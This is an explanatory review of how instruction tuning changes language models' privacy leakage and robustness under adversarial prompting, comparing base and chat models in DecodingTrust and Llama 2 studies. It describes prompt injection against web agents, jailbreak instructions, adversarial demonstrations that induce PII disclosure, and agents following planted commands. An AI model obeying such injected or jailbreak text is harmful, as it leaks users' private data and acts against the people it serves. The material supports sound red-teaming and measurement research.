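# How instruction tuning affects privacy and robustness weaknesses of language models under adversarial prompting

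## What does instruction tuning change, and what counts as a failure?

To make an AI assistant, a developer first trains a large language model, called a base model, to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Instruction tuning then trains the base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it follows instructions.

Assistants made this way can disclose private information, and altered or planted text can mislead them. An attacker can exploit both weaknesses through the prompt alone. Researchers call this adversarial prompting. It is hard to say whether instruction tuning reduces or worsens these weaknesses, partly because tuning makes a model better at following requests in general, including an attacker's.

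### From base model to tuned model

A base model treats an instruction as text to complete, as Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush, but tuning changed what came after the name. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

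The training that brings this about is close to what came before. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, keeps the next-token objective of the original training and changes the data (a token is a word or a chunk of one). With $x$ for the instruction and $y$ for the response, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

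$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training pairs, $\phi$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the response given the instruction. The model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\phi(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

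If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a response, the product of the probabilities is 0.36 and the loss is −ln 0.36, about 1.02. If training raises the first two probabilities to 0.9, the product becomes 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.32.

The formula has no term for privacy, harm, or who wrote the instruction, so any caution a model gains at this stage comes from the training pairs. A pair whose response gives out a phone number makes the model more likely to give out phone numbers, and a pair whose response declines makes it less likely to. The number of pairs varies widely. OpenAI used roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, while *Instella* (2025) reports using 2.3 million instruction–response pairs for a small open model.

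Supervised tuning shows a model how to respond, but not which of two responses is better. Preference training teaches this using comparisons between responses to the same prompt, made by people or sometimes by other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model is trained to predict the comparisons, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to score well on the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Lambert stresses that supervised tuning works token by token towards one given answer, whereas preference training evaluates whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Some recipes add more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as the mathematics problems in *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

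Safety training differs from other instruction tuning more in its data than in its algorithm. Developers add harmful requests paired with refusals, or preference pairs in which the refusal is the preferred response. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) added up to 2,000 safety examples to ordinary instruction-tuning data and found no strong loss of performance. It states with certainty that too much safety training would at some point compromise a model's behaviour, perhaps by making it refuse harmless requests.

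Released models, often labelled "chat" or "instruct", usually mix all three kinds of training because each supplies something the others lack. Safety data alone also teaches a model to refuse too readily. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) added general instruction data because its safety data paired short task requests almost only with refusals. To keep the general data free of safety training, the paper removed every row of a public instruction set that came from a known safety collection and every reply that opened with a refusal.

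Preference data contain the same ingredients. The 478,000 preference pairs for a Portuguese model include three safety datasets, according to the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026). None of the sources for the 378,301 pairs used to train OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute, carries a safety label, but some of the pairs reuse safety prompts from the supervised stage, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). The term "tuned model" therefore covers several kinds of training, of which instruction tuning in the narrow sense is only one, and comparing a base model with its chat version measures their combined effect.

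### Where a secret can leak from

A model can leak private information from its weights or from its input. Language models memorise some of their training text, and getting a model to reproduce that text is called training-data extraction. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, tested for this with the Enron corpus, which contains more than 600,000 real emails from about 150 people. They gave a model the 50, 100 or 200 tokens preceding an email address in the corpus and checked whether it wrote the address next.

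Context leakage occurs when a model discloses text from its current input to someone who should not have it, so it does not depend on memorised data. That input may include a user's details, a developer's hidden instructions (the system prompt), or documents that a search step has just fetched, as in retrieval-augmented generation. Li and colleagues built 1,800 prompts to test for this leakage, 100 for each of 18 types of personally identifiable information (PII), such as a name with a phone number. In each prompt, the user told the model something, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it directly.

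The design is a little odd because the same person supplies the secret and asks for it. An assistant that tells a user their own phone number harms nobody. The test stands in for cases where the secret belongs to someone else, such as a previous user of a shared assistant or a company whose files the assistant searches.

The two failures call for different remedies. Deleting a person's emails from the training data does not stop an assistant from repeating them from a retrieved document. Even a model that has memorised nothing about anyone can leak its context, because it only has to find a detail in a text and repeat it on request, which is the kind of task people tune models to do.

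### How a prompt can mislead

The oldest way to mislead a language model is to alter the wording of its input. By misspelling a word or swapping in a synonym, an attacker can make the model classify a film review as negative when a human would still read it as favourable. Asante and colleagues used AdvGLUE++, a collection of altered inputs covering three tasks: judging sentiment (SST-2), spotting duplicate questions (QQP) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

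Adversarial demonstrations exploit models' tendency to continue the pattern of examples in a prompt. Asante and colleagues showed models several exchanges in which the assistant discloses someone's PII, then asked for another person's. In a companion condition, the examples showed refusals. In such a test, the model leaks text from its context, so the same experiment involves both a robustness failure (copying bad examples) and a privacy failure (disclosure). Many tests combine a route to failure with an outcome in this way, and their results are easy to misread when a report mentions only one of the two.

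In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model should treat only as data, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests this on copies of a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. A user asks an AI agent (a model that can click, type and call other software) to do something harmless, such as comment on a post. The attacker, who can write posts and comments like any other member, has left instructions on the page for the agent to do something else, such as change the email address on the user's account.

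OWASP, a software-security organisation, ranks prompt injection first on its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) cites that ranking but objects to the usual definition, "instructions hidden in data", because an attacker can make a disclosure seem appropriate by misrepresenting the situation, without writing anything that looks like a command. Detectors of injected prompts scored between 0.43 and 0.59 against such attacks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The objection is fair, but most existing benchmarks use the narrower definition, so their results mainly apply to instructions hidden in data.

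A related failure is the jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model drop its refusals. The user is the attacker and the developer's rules are the target, whereas in a prompt injection the user is normally the victim. A jailbreak can also lead to a privacy failure when someone uses it to extract memorised data. Since a jailbreak requires refusals to get around, it is slightly strange to ask whether a base model with no safety training resists jailbreaks.

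### Counting failures

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 times for a phone number that appeared earlier in the conversation. The model reveals the number in 12 responses, declines in 150, and rambles, changes the subject or makes up a number in the other 38. The leakage rate is 12/200, or 6%, and the refusal rate is 150/200, or 75%. The remaining 19% of responses, which are neither leaks nor refusals, also matter a good deal.

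Definitions of leakage vary too. For the Enron test, Asante and colleagues average three rates: how often the model gets the whole email address, the part before the @ sign, and the domain after it. For Llama 2 Base 7B, with 200 tokens of preceding text, these were 0.72%, 2.93% and 2.71%, which average to 2.12%. This headline figure is about three times the share of whole addresses recovered, and it includes domains, which seldom identify anybody on their own.

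Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted output. If 50 attacks yield 10 such outputs, the rate is 20%. The judge of what counts as success may be a person, a keyword search or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much else can go wrong in measuring this rate. Published rates often count the attacker's goals instead of the attempts, and count a goal as met if any attempt at it worked. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attacker gets ten independent tries per goal, the rate for the same model rises from 20% to about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

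Chouldechova and colleagues give a worse example from an earlier study, which credited one jailbreak method with 89% success on Llama 2 13B Chat and a rival method with 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. Even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When they sampled 50 responses to each request at a very random setting, at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

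The judge adds errors of its own. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to report is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Take two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 90% of successes and flags 30% of failures on one system, it reports 60%. If the figures are 76% and 16% on the other, it reports 46%. Base models and tuned models write very different sorts of text, so a comparison between them is a likely place for this kind of distortion.

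Robustness to altered wording is usually measured by the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy on the altered versions. The drop should be reported with both accuracies because it can mislead on its own. Suppose model A falls from 90% to 70% and model B falls from 60% to 50%. B's drop is half as large, but A is more accurate on altered inputs than B is on clean ones. If the task has two equally common answers, random guessing scores 50%, so B has lost its whole margin over guessing while A has kept half of its own. A would therefore be the better choice for a hostile setting.

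Results from Asante and colleagues show why this matters in practice. They studied compression, which shrinks a model by discarding the less important parts of its weight matrices. After heavy compression, the sentiment-task drop of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 7B fell from 21.9 points to 0.015. They interpret this as a gain in robustness and support it with a mathematical argument based on how small singular values amplify disturbances in the input. They may be right, but a model that compression had reduced to guessing would produce the same figure. When they used the same method to compress Llama 2 Base 13B even more heavily, the drop was −3.53, meaning that the model did better on attacked sentences than on clean ones. Compression had clearly damaged this model, since its score on a two-way test of moral judgement fell from 53% to 5%.

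### Incapacity that looks like caution

The privacy measures have the same problem, which is the central difficulty in comparing base models with tuned ones. A base model can appear to protect private information only because it cannot follow the request. If a prompt asks for a phone number mentioned earlier, the model may continue with another question or with the rest of an imaginary web form. The leakage rate is then zero, even though the model has no safeguard against revealing the number.

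The table gives results from Asante and colleagues for models asked to disclose PII from their context. The "neither" column is simple subtraction.

| Model | Refuses when asked directly | Leaks when asked directly | Neither | Leaks after examples of leaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Base 7B | 0.42% | 0.00% | 99.58% | 0.92% |
| Llama 2 Base 13B | 2.42% | 5.67% | 91.91% | 33.53% |
| Llama 2 Base 13B, compressed | 0.00% | 47.25% | 52.75% | 31.52% |

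Judged only on leakage, the 7B model scores perfectly when asked directly, but it also hardly ever refuses, so almost all its responses are neither leaks nor refusals. The 13B model leaks a little when asked directly and in a third of cases after examples of leaking, as one would expect if it had failed to recognize the request from the question alone. The 7B model's behavior barely changes after examples of leaking, but it refuses 30% of the time after examples of refusal. This suggests it can copy at least an easy pattern, since refusing takes only a stock phrase rather than the right number.

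Direct leakage rose from about 6% to 47% after compression, even though compression ought to make a model less able. Asante and colleagues attribute the increase to damage to the mechanisms that produce refusals. However, the uncompressed model refused only 2.42% of direct requests, so there was little refusal behavior to damage. Another possibility is that the compressed model tends to repeat chunks of its prompt, which contains the secret. If so, making a model less able can increase leakage as well as reduce it.

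The problem is larger with agents, which can fail to complete an attack because they lack the skill. In the *WASP* tests, agents began to carry out the planted instruction in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, but finished the attacker's task in only 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence", and it lasts only until the agents improve. An earlier benchmark paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), noted that models which are poor at ordinary tasks often fail at the attacker's task too, even after an injection has redirected them. Inaction can also make agents look secure. In one set of trials for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded, but the logs showed that agents often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. To reduce this effect, the researchers used a prompt that told the agents to act more independently.

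Several methods help distinguish caution from incapacity, though none is complete. The easiest is to report refusals alongside leaks. Llama 2 Chat 7B leaked at most 0.01% in the Enron test and refused 77% to 82% of the prompts, so its low leak rate was at least accompanied by frequent refusals. However, a refusal does not show whether the model could have complied, and Chouldechova and colleagues note growing doubt about equating refusal with safety. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) sorted failed attacks on web agents into refusals, timeouts, blocks and invalid runs, and counted only the refusals as the model's own safeguards at work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for reporting ordinary task performance alongside every attack result. For context leakage, a control question would serve the same purpose. If a conversation includes both a phone number and the name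 of a restaurant, testers could also ask for the restaurant. If the model cannot name it, its failure to reveal the phone number is not evidence of caution.

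## How do tuned models compare with their base versions under attack?

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two OpenAI assistants, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on privacy, altered wording, misleading examples and five other aspects of trustworthiness. GPT-4 was generally more trustworthy on standard tests but easier to manipulate with misleading prompts. Wang and colleagues suggested this was because GPT-4 follows instructions, including bad ones, more precisely.

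If they are right, instruction tuning makes models more vulnerable, because it teaches them to follow instructions. But both assistants were already tuned, so comparing them cannot show the effect of tuning, which requires testing the same model before and after. Asante and colleagues did this in 2025 with the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, using tests mostly taken from *DecodingTrust*.

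The chat versions did better than the base versions in some tests and worse in others. They revealed far fewer memorised email addresses. They also leaked fewer secrets when the prompt contained examples of refusal, but slightly more when it contained examples of disclosure. They lost more accuracy on altered sentences in most tests, and judged more immoral acts acceptable under jailbreak instructions. However, several of the results against the chat models look weaker given how the base models behaved.

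### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

The versions that Wang and colleagues tested date from March 2023 and are long obsolete, but researchers still use the tests.

Wang and colleagues first tested altered wording with AdvGLUE, an existing collection of sentences changed to fool language models. GPT-4 got 78% of them right on average and GPT-3.5 got 67%, while the best earlier model on the benchmark's leaderboard got 66%. They then made a harder set, AdvGLUE++, by changing words in ordinary test sentences to fool the open assistants Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. Many of these changes also fooled GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose accuracy on the sentences aimed at Alpaca was 56% and 49% respectively. These sentences contain no hostile instructions, and GPT-4, which follows instructions better than GPT-3.5, was also more robust on them.

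GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 when the prompt contained a false pattern. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used sixteen negative film-review sentences as worked examples, inserting a nonsense word into eight of them and labelling those eight positive. The trick then worked on 89% of new sentences containing the word for GPT-4 and 30% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still labelled 95% of clean sentences correctly. When the examples were a random mix of positive and negative, the success rates were 11% for GPT-4 and 17% for GPT-3.5. Stating the false rule in the task description raised them to 100% and 35%, which is some of the paper's most direct evidence that the models follow misleading instructions.

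The jailbreak test used only instructions to attack the models. The models judged whether short descriptions of behaviour were wrong, and the score was the share of 200 immoral acts that they labelled acceptable. With no attack, GPT-3.5 scored 6% and GPT-4 scored 4%. An instruction that redefined what counts as wrong raised these rates to 20% and 100%. But a bare request to answer in a jailbroken way raised GPT-3.5's rate to 33% and GPT-4's to only 14%. A rate of 100% is also less serious than it sounds, because a model that labels everything acceptable when told to is following an instruction and may still be able to recognise wrongdoing.

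The models' privacy ranking depended on the test. Wang and colleagues tested whether models leaked personally identifiable information (PII) shared in conversation, using 18 types of PII and 100 runs per type, the same numbers as Li and colleagues. With a system prompt instructing them to protect these details, GPT-4 protected all of them, but GPT-3.5 leaked phone numbers, passwords and several other types. After three examples of disclosure, both models leaked every type, though GPT-4 still leaked less overall.

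GPT-4 protected personal news less well than the other model. Someone told the model in confidence about a divorce, a lay-off or a similar event, and the tester then asked whether the model could inform a third person. GPT-4 sometimes took the question as a request and began writing to that person. When the tester instead asked whether telling the person would be appropriate, neither model leaked the news in any run.

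*DecodingTrust* compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with earlier results for GPT-Neo, a family of much smaller open base models. Given the 200 tokens before an email address in the Enron emails, the GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters produced the whole address 8.8% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-3.5 and 3.2% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-Neo when the prompt gave a person's name and five examples of other people's names and addresses, all with the same domain as the target. When the request was a full sentence, GPT-4 got 48% of addresses right and GPT-Neo got 37%. Some of these were probably guesses, since an address can often be worked out from a name and a domain. When the examples had other domains, neither OpenAI model reached 1%.

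Wang and colleagues also compared the assistants with GPT-3, an untuned model, in a test for toxic language. The largest version of GPT-3 produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 31% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4. A hostile system prompt raised GPT-4's figure to 100%. They report no result for GPT-3 with the hostile prompt, so GPT-3 might have done just as badly.

An appendix extends the tests to six open models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat, Alpaca and Vicuna, but doesn't compare any of them with its own base version. The scoring would also obscure the effect of tuning, because part of the privacy score averages how much a model leaks after seeing examples of refusal with how much it leaks after seeing examples of disclosure. A model that leaks very little in one case and a lot in the other could get the same score as a model that leaks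 a moderate amount in both.

### Memorised email addresses

In the Llama 2 comparison, the benefit of tuning is clearest in the Enron test. The table gives Asante and colleagues' results with 50, 100 and 200 tokens of preceding text. Average leakage again counts partial as well as whole addresses.

| Model | Average leakage (50 / 100 / 200 tokens) | Whole address (50 / 100 / 200) | Refusals (50 / 100 / 200) |
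|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 1.81% / 2.05% / 2.12% | 0.69% / 0.67% / 0.72% | 0.09% / 0.07% / 0.07% |
| Chat 7B | 0.01% / 0.01% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 0.00% / 0.00% | 82.11% / 77.20% / 77.11% |
| Base 13B | 1.35% / 1.57% / 1.91% | 0.39% / 0.40% / 0.60% | 0.42% / 0.33% / 0.24% |
| Chat 13B | 0.01% / 0.01% / 0.02% | 0.00% / 0.00% / 0.00% | 66.01% / 61.79% / 58.09% |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. Two tables in its main text print, under the label "Base", numbers that the appendix gives for models with further training on mathematics.)

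Longer context helps the base models recall addresses but makes almost no difference to the chat models. Asante and colleagues attribute this difference to training. They suggest that a base model uses the extra text as a cue for what comes next, while tuning may have taught the chat model to avoid repeating text word for word and to decline requests.

Refusals cannot fully explain the chat model's lower leakage. With 200 tokens of context, Chat 13B refused 58% of the prompts. If it had leaked at the base model's rate of 1.91% on the other 42%, its overall leakage would have been about 0.8%, but it was 0.02%, one fortieth of that. Perhaps the model happened to refuse the prompts whose addresses it remembered best. A simpler possibility is that a chat model shown a fragment of an email often comments on it or replies to it, while a base model continues writing the email.

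If so, the test suits base models unusually well, and the chat models' near-zero figures may not hold for other attacks. How a request is laid out can affect the result. In the *DecodingTrust* test where the prompt gave a name and a domain but no examples, GPT-3.5 produced 0.21% of addresses when asked in a full sentence and 5.01% when the same request looked like a form to fill in. It tended to answer the full sentence with words such as "unknown". Asante and colleagues did not try form-style prompts on Llama 2.

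Asante and colleagues also ran the Enron test on two newer models, Qwen-2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters, but only on the base versions. Average leakage was between 0.42% and 0.55%, and the models refused about 5% of prompts. At 200 tokens, they leaked less than a quarter as much as the Llama 2 base models, and they refused far more often. Their pretraining data may already have contained assistant-style text, including refusals. Asante and colleagues call the pattern consistent with Llama 2, but leakage rose with longer context only in the Llama 2 base models. Because the test included no chat version of Qwen, it doesn't directly measure the effect of tuning, but it does show that base models can differ considerably before tuning.

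### Secrets told in conversation

The examples in the prompt matter far more when the secret is in the conversation. With no examples, neither chat model leaked anything when asked directly, and both refused about 99% of the time. The next table shows the results when the prompt first gave examples of refusal or disclosure.

| Model | Leaks after examples of refusal | Refuses after examples of refusal | Leaks after examples of disclosure | Refuses after examples of disclosure |
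|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 0.61% | 30.22% | 0.92% | 0.21% |
| Chat 7B | 0.00% | 99.92% | 1.81% | 98.14% |
| Base 13B | 3.33% | 49.33% | 33.53% | 32.89% |
| Chat 13B | 0.00% | 99.38% | 34.83% | 64.50% |

The chat models do clearly better than their base versions after protective examples. But Chat 13B goes from leaking nothing to leaking in more than a third of cases after hostile examples. Asante and colleagues conclude that the model's strict adherence to prompts has become a weakness.

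The tuned 13B model does much worse with hostile examples than without them, but it leaks only 1.3 percentage points more than the base model. That gap would be well within sampling error if each condition had 1,800 prompts, as in the original benchmark. The 7B gap is less likely to be due to chance, but it is under one point. It is fair to conclude from the table that hostile examples cancel the advantage of tuning at 13B, but there is little or no support for the claim that tuning makes leakage worse.

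Base 13B either leaked or refused in 66% of its responses to hostile examples, while Chat 13B did so in 99%. Among those responses, the base model leaked in about half and the chat model in about 35%. Tuning seems to have turned most of the responses that neither leaked nor refused into refusals, without much changing the number of leaks.

Size mattered more than tuning in this test. Switching from protective to hostile examples raised leakage by 30 points in Base 13B and 35 in Chat 13B, but by less than 2 in either 7B model. Asante and colleagues suggest that smaller models may resist because they have less capacity. That fits Base 7B, which rarely did anything relevant, but it fits Chat 7B less well. Chat 7B refused 98% of the time, yet after further training on mathematics or code it leaked in 26% to 30% of cases, so it must have been able to find and repeat the details.

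As Asante and colleagues describe the design, the protective prompt includes both examples and an explicit instruction to withhold private information, while the hostile prompt has examples but no such instruction. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the examples with the effect of the instruction. A third prompt, with hostile examples and the instruction to withhold, would have shown which one a tuned model gives more weight to.

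### Altered sentences

Asante and colleagues describe chat models as the most fragile when the input is reworded. The accuracy drops support this in five of six comparisons, but the underlying accuracies make the result less clear. The tasks are again sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | Altered accuracy | Drop (points) |
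|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Base 7B | 0.52% | 0.38% | 0.14 |
| SST-2 | Chat 7B | 91.62% | 69.51% | 22.11 |
| SST-2 | Base 13B | 92.85% | 74.07% | 18.78 |
| SST-2 | Chat 13B | 87.62% | 46.07% | 41.55 |
| QQP | Base 7B | 23.59% | 13.70% | 9.90 |
| QQP | Chat 7B | 53.26% | 18.80% | 34.46 |
| QQP | Base 13B | 73.81% | 36.30% | 37.51 |
| QQP | Chat 13B | 51.52% | 18.89% | 32.63 |
| MNLI | Base 7B | 17.10% | 12.38% | 4.70 |
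| MNLI | Chat 7B | 50.50% | 32.84% | 17.66 |
| MNLI | Base 13B | 17.89% | 11.14% | 6.80 |
| MNLI | Chat 13B | 58.05% | 26.65% | 31.40 |

Base 7B has by far the smallest drop on sentiment, 0.14 points, because it got almost every clean sentence wrong and its score had little room to fall. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score this far below that almost certainly means that the model failed to give usable labels. *DecodingTrust*, whose framework Asante and colleagues follow, counts such answers as wrong.

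The same objection applies to most of the table. Base 7B scores below random guessing on all three tasks, and Base 13B does so on MNLI, which has three possible answers. In these four comparisons, the chat version loses more accuracy but is still more accurate on altered sentences, so it is the better choice for a hostile setting.

That leaves two comparisons in which the base model could do the task. On sentiment, Base 13B is slightly ahead of Chat 13B before the attack and 28 points ahead after it, which is good evidence that the tuned model is more fragile. On duplicate questions, the base model loses more accuracy but still ends with nearly twice the chat model's. The chat model was close to guessing before anyone altered the questions, so the result may reflect how it handled the task format more than how it handled attacks.

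Under attack, the 7B Qwen-2.5 base model lost 63.4 points of accuracy on QQP and the 14B base model lost 63.9, far more than any of the four Llama 2 models lost on any task. Both must have started with a clean accuracy of at least 63.4%, so they could do the task without tuning. These results suggest that large drops are linked to being able to do the task at least as much as to tuning.

The attacks may also favour base models. AdvGLUE++ contains sentences altered to fool Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, which are all tuned versions of the first LLaMA. Changes that fool one tuned model may well work better on another tuned model than on a base model. Creating new attacks for each version of Llama 2 would remove this problem.

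### Jailbreak instructions

For the last test, Asante and colleagues reused the five jailbreak instructions from *DecodingTrust* and averaged the share of immoral acts that each model judged acceptable. Both chat models did worse than their base versions. At 7B, the rate was 45.10% for the chat model and 10.20% for the base model, a gap of about 35 percentage points. At 13B, the rates were 38.30% and 22.30%, a gap of about 16 points.

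Unlike Wang and colleagues, they do not report the rate without a jailbreak instruction, so we cannot tell from the table how much of each figure the instructions caused. This is a serious gap for the base models. A model that answered "wrong" nine times in ten, whatever it read, would pass only 10% of immoral acts and would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of moral and immoral acts. Base 7B passed 10.20% under attack and scored 50.59% on the ordinary moral-judgement test, so its apparent resistance could simply be a tendency to answer "wrong".

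Refusals make the comparison even harder. The table gives no rate for compressed models that refused every prompt, which suggests that refusals are excluded from the calculation. If so, the chat models' percentages cover only the prompts they answered, and there is no way to tell how many those were.

### Is obedience the explanation?

Asante and colleagues attribute the split to tuning that makes models stick closely to the prompt, whether that helps or hurts. Wang and colleagues offered essentially the same explanation for GPT-4. It is plausible and fits the jailbreak results fairly well, since those prompts contain instructions that a more obedient model would follow. But even on jailbreak prompts, Chat 13B was less easily misled than Chat 7B, whereas GPT-4 was mostly more easily misled than the weaker GPT-3.5.

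Instruction-following doesn't explain the results on altered sentences well, because a misspelling or a synonym contains no instruction to follow. If Chat 13B really is more fragile on sentiment tasks, the cause must be something else, such as a narrower interpretation of the task or attacks that happened to work better on tuned models.

Base models copy patterns from worked examples without any tuning, and Base 13B copied the hostile examples about as often as Chat 13B. GPT-4 followed instructions better than GPT-3.5 but leaked less PII after the same kind of examples. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better training against requests for PII. That may be true, but then the theory that obedience causes leaks fits either result, because safety training can explain why a model that follows instructions better leaks less.

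Asante and colleagues also used activations and the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each type of layer contributed to the output, then measured how much these estimates changed between clean and altered sentences. They argue that base models react more strongly internally to altered text and that this reaction may help protect them. The averages fit this argument at 13B, where the base model's estimates changed more in all eight types of layer, but at 7B the chat model's changed more in seven of the eight. The 7B base model's internal reactions are also hard to interpret because it could not do the tasks.

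*The Model's Tell* (2026), a later paper, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text to detect attempts to extract confidential context. It compares paired base and tuned models from three families, scoring the detector by the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. The average score was 0.981 for base models and 0.991 for tuned ones. So nearly all the information needed to recognise such an attack is present before instruction tuning, even though base models seldom refuse. Tuning may mostly connect that information to a response, and hostile examples may weaken the connection without making the attack harder to recognise. The experiments in the Llama 2 comparison test neither this idea nor the obedience explanation.

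To isolate the effect of instruction following, one would need models that differ in little else. Llama 2 Chat went through supervised tuning, RLHF and safety training that Llama 2 Base did not. Meta released no intermediate versions, so Asante and colleagues could not test the stages one at a time.

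## Which stage of training causes the change?

Llama 2 cannot be used to determine which stage of training matters, so the evidence has to come from other models. Researchers can compare model families whose developers tuned them differently, but it is better to tune one model and test it after every stage. Studies that do this suggest that supervised tuning does the most to make a model decline harmful requests, provided the training data contain refusals. Preference training on general-purpose data then tends to make the model more compliant again, including with requests for private details.

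### Tuning with and without refusals

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, compared 19 existing variants of five open model families, all long since superseded. They attacked the models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, from toxic language to privacy. The attacks used adversarial demonstrations, which paired each unwanted answer with a line of supposed inner thought in favour of giving it.

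Four of the families had both a base and a tuned version. Averaged over the eight aspects, attacks succeeded more often against the tuned versions of Falcon and Mistral than against their base versions, and less often against the tuned versions of MPT and Llama 2. Mo and colleagues attribute this difference to the content of the tuning. The developers of Falcon and Mistral focused on teaching the models to follow instructions, and Mistral's developers added no moderation. MPT-chat's training data included Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless responses, and Llama 2 Chat was trained with RLHF aimed partly at safety.

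This reading is sensible, but it rests on only two families on each side, and they differ in much besides safety training. On five of the eight aspects, attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time across the 19 variants, which left little room for base and tuned versions to differ. Most of the gap between their averages probably came from the other three aspects: toxic language, choosing a made-up answer over a correct one, and unfair predictions of people's incomes.

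Privacy was one of the five. Attacks succeeded 99.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the variants, so the test is of little use for comparing them.

The test also probably does not measure privacy. A success rate of 99.8% mostly shows that the models can find a number in a short text. The prompt listed several people's phone numbers and asked for one of them. Nothing in it marked the numbers as confidential, and the worked example showed the assistant answering the same kind of question correctly. A user who pastes in a contact list and asks for a number would want the model to answer. Whether the answer violates anyone's privacy depends on who is asking and what the number's owner agreed to, and the prompt specifies neither.

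Mo and colleagues also ran an attack from *DecodingTrust* that used worked examples of disclosure, and it succeeded 96.8% of the time on average across the 19 variants. One of these was Llama 2 Chat 7B, which leaked in under 2% of cases after hostile examples when Asante and colleagues tested it. If it had leaked that rarely for Mo and colleagues, their average could not have exceeded 95%, even if the other 18 variants had leaked every time. The two teams must have set up the test differently, perhaps in how they formatted the conversation or whether they told the model that the details were private. Such choices seem to affect a model's score at least as much as its training does.

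### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why following instructions and staying safe can conflict. Developers train an assistant to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak makes them conflict, for example by adding an instruction that is harmless in itself but incompatible with refusing. The model then has to depart from a behaviour that training rewarded, and sometimes that behaviour is refusal. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. They also describe a second weakness, mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow a harmful request in a form that none of its refusal examples resembled.

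Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by designing new attacks based on them for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time. The attacks worked on all 32 harmful requests in a set adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. Stronger evidence comes from a control experiment that kept the form of one attack but reversed its instructions, so that they no longer conflicted with refusing. GPT-4 then produced no prohibited content for any request.

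If they are right, scaling models up will not solve the problem, because the conflict comes from what training rewards and a more capable model understands more kinds of request that safety training missed. The account fits the results for Falcon and Mistral, whose tuning strengthened instruction following without much to oppose it. But like the obedience explanation, it would fit almost any result. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats it as a prominent hypothesis and says the causes of jailbreaks are not sufficiently understood. The account also doesn't identify which stage of training causes the change.

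### Two ways to train on preferences

Li and colleagues tested directly which stage causes the change, using four small models (Pythia at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the original Llama at 7 billion). They measured each model before tuning, after supervised tuning and after preference training. For preference training, they trained two separate versions of each supervised model, one with PPO and one with DPO.

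The data were about 100,000 items from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless responses. Each item has a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that people preferred and a response $y_l$ that they rejected. Supervised tuning uses only the preferred responses. PPO also needs a reward model $r_\theta$, which gives every response a score and which developers train by minimising

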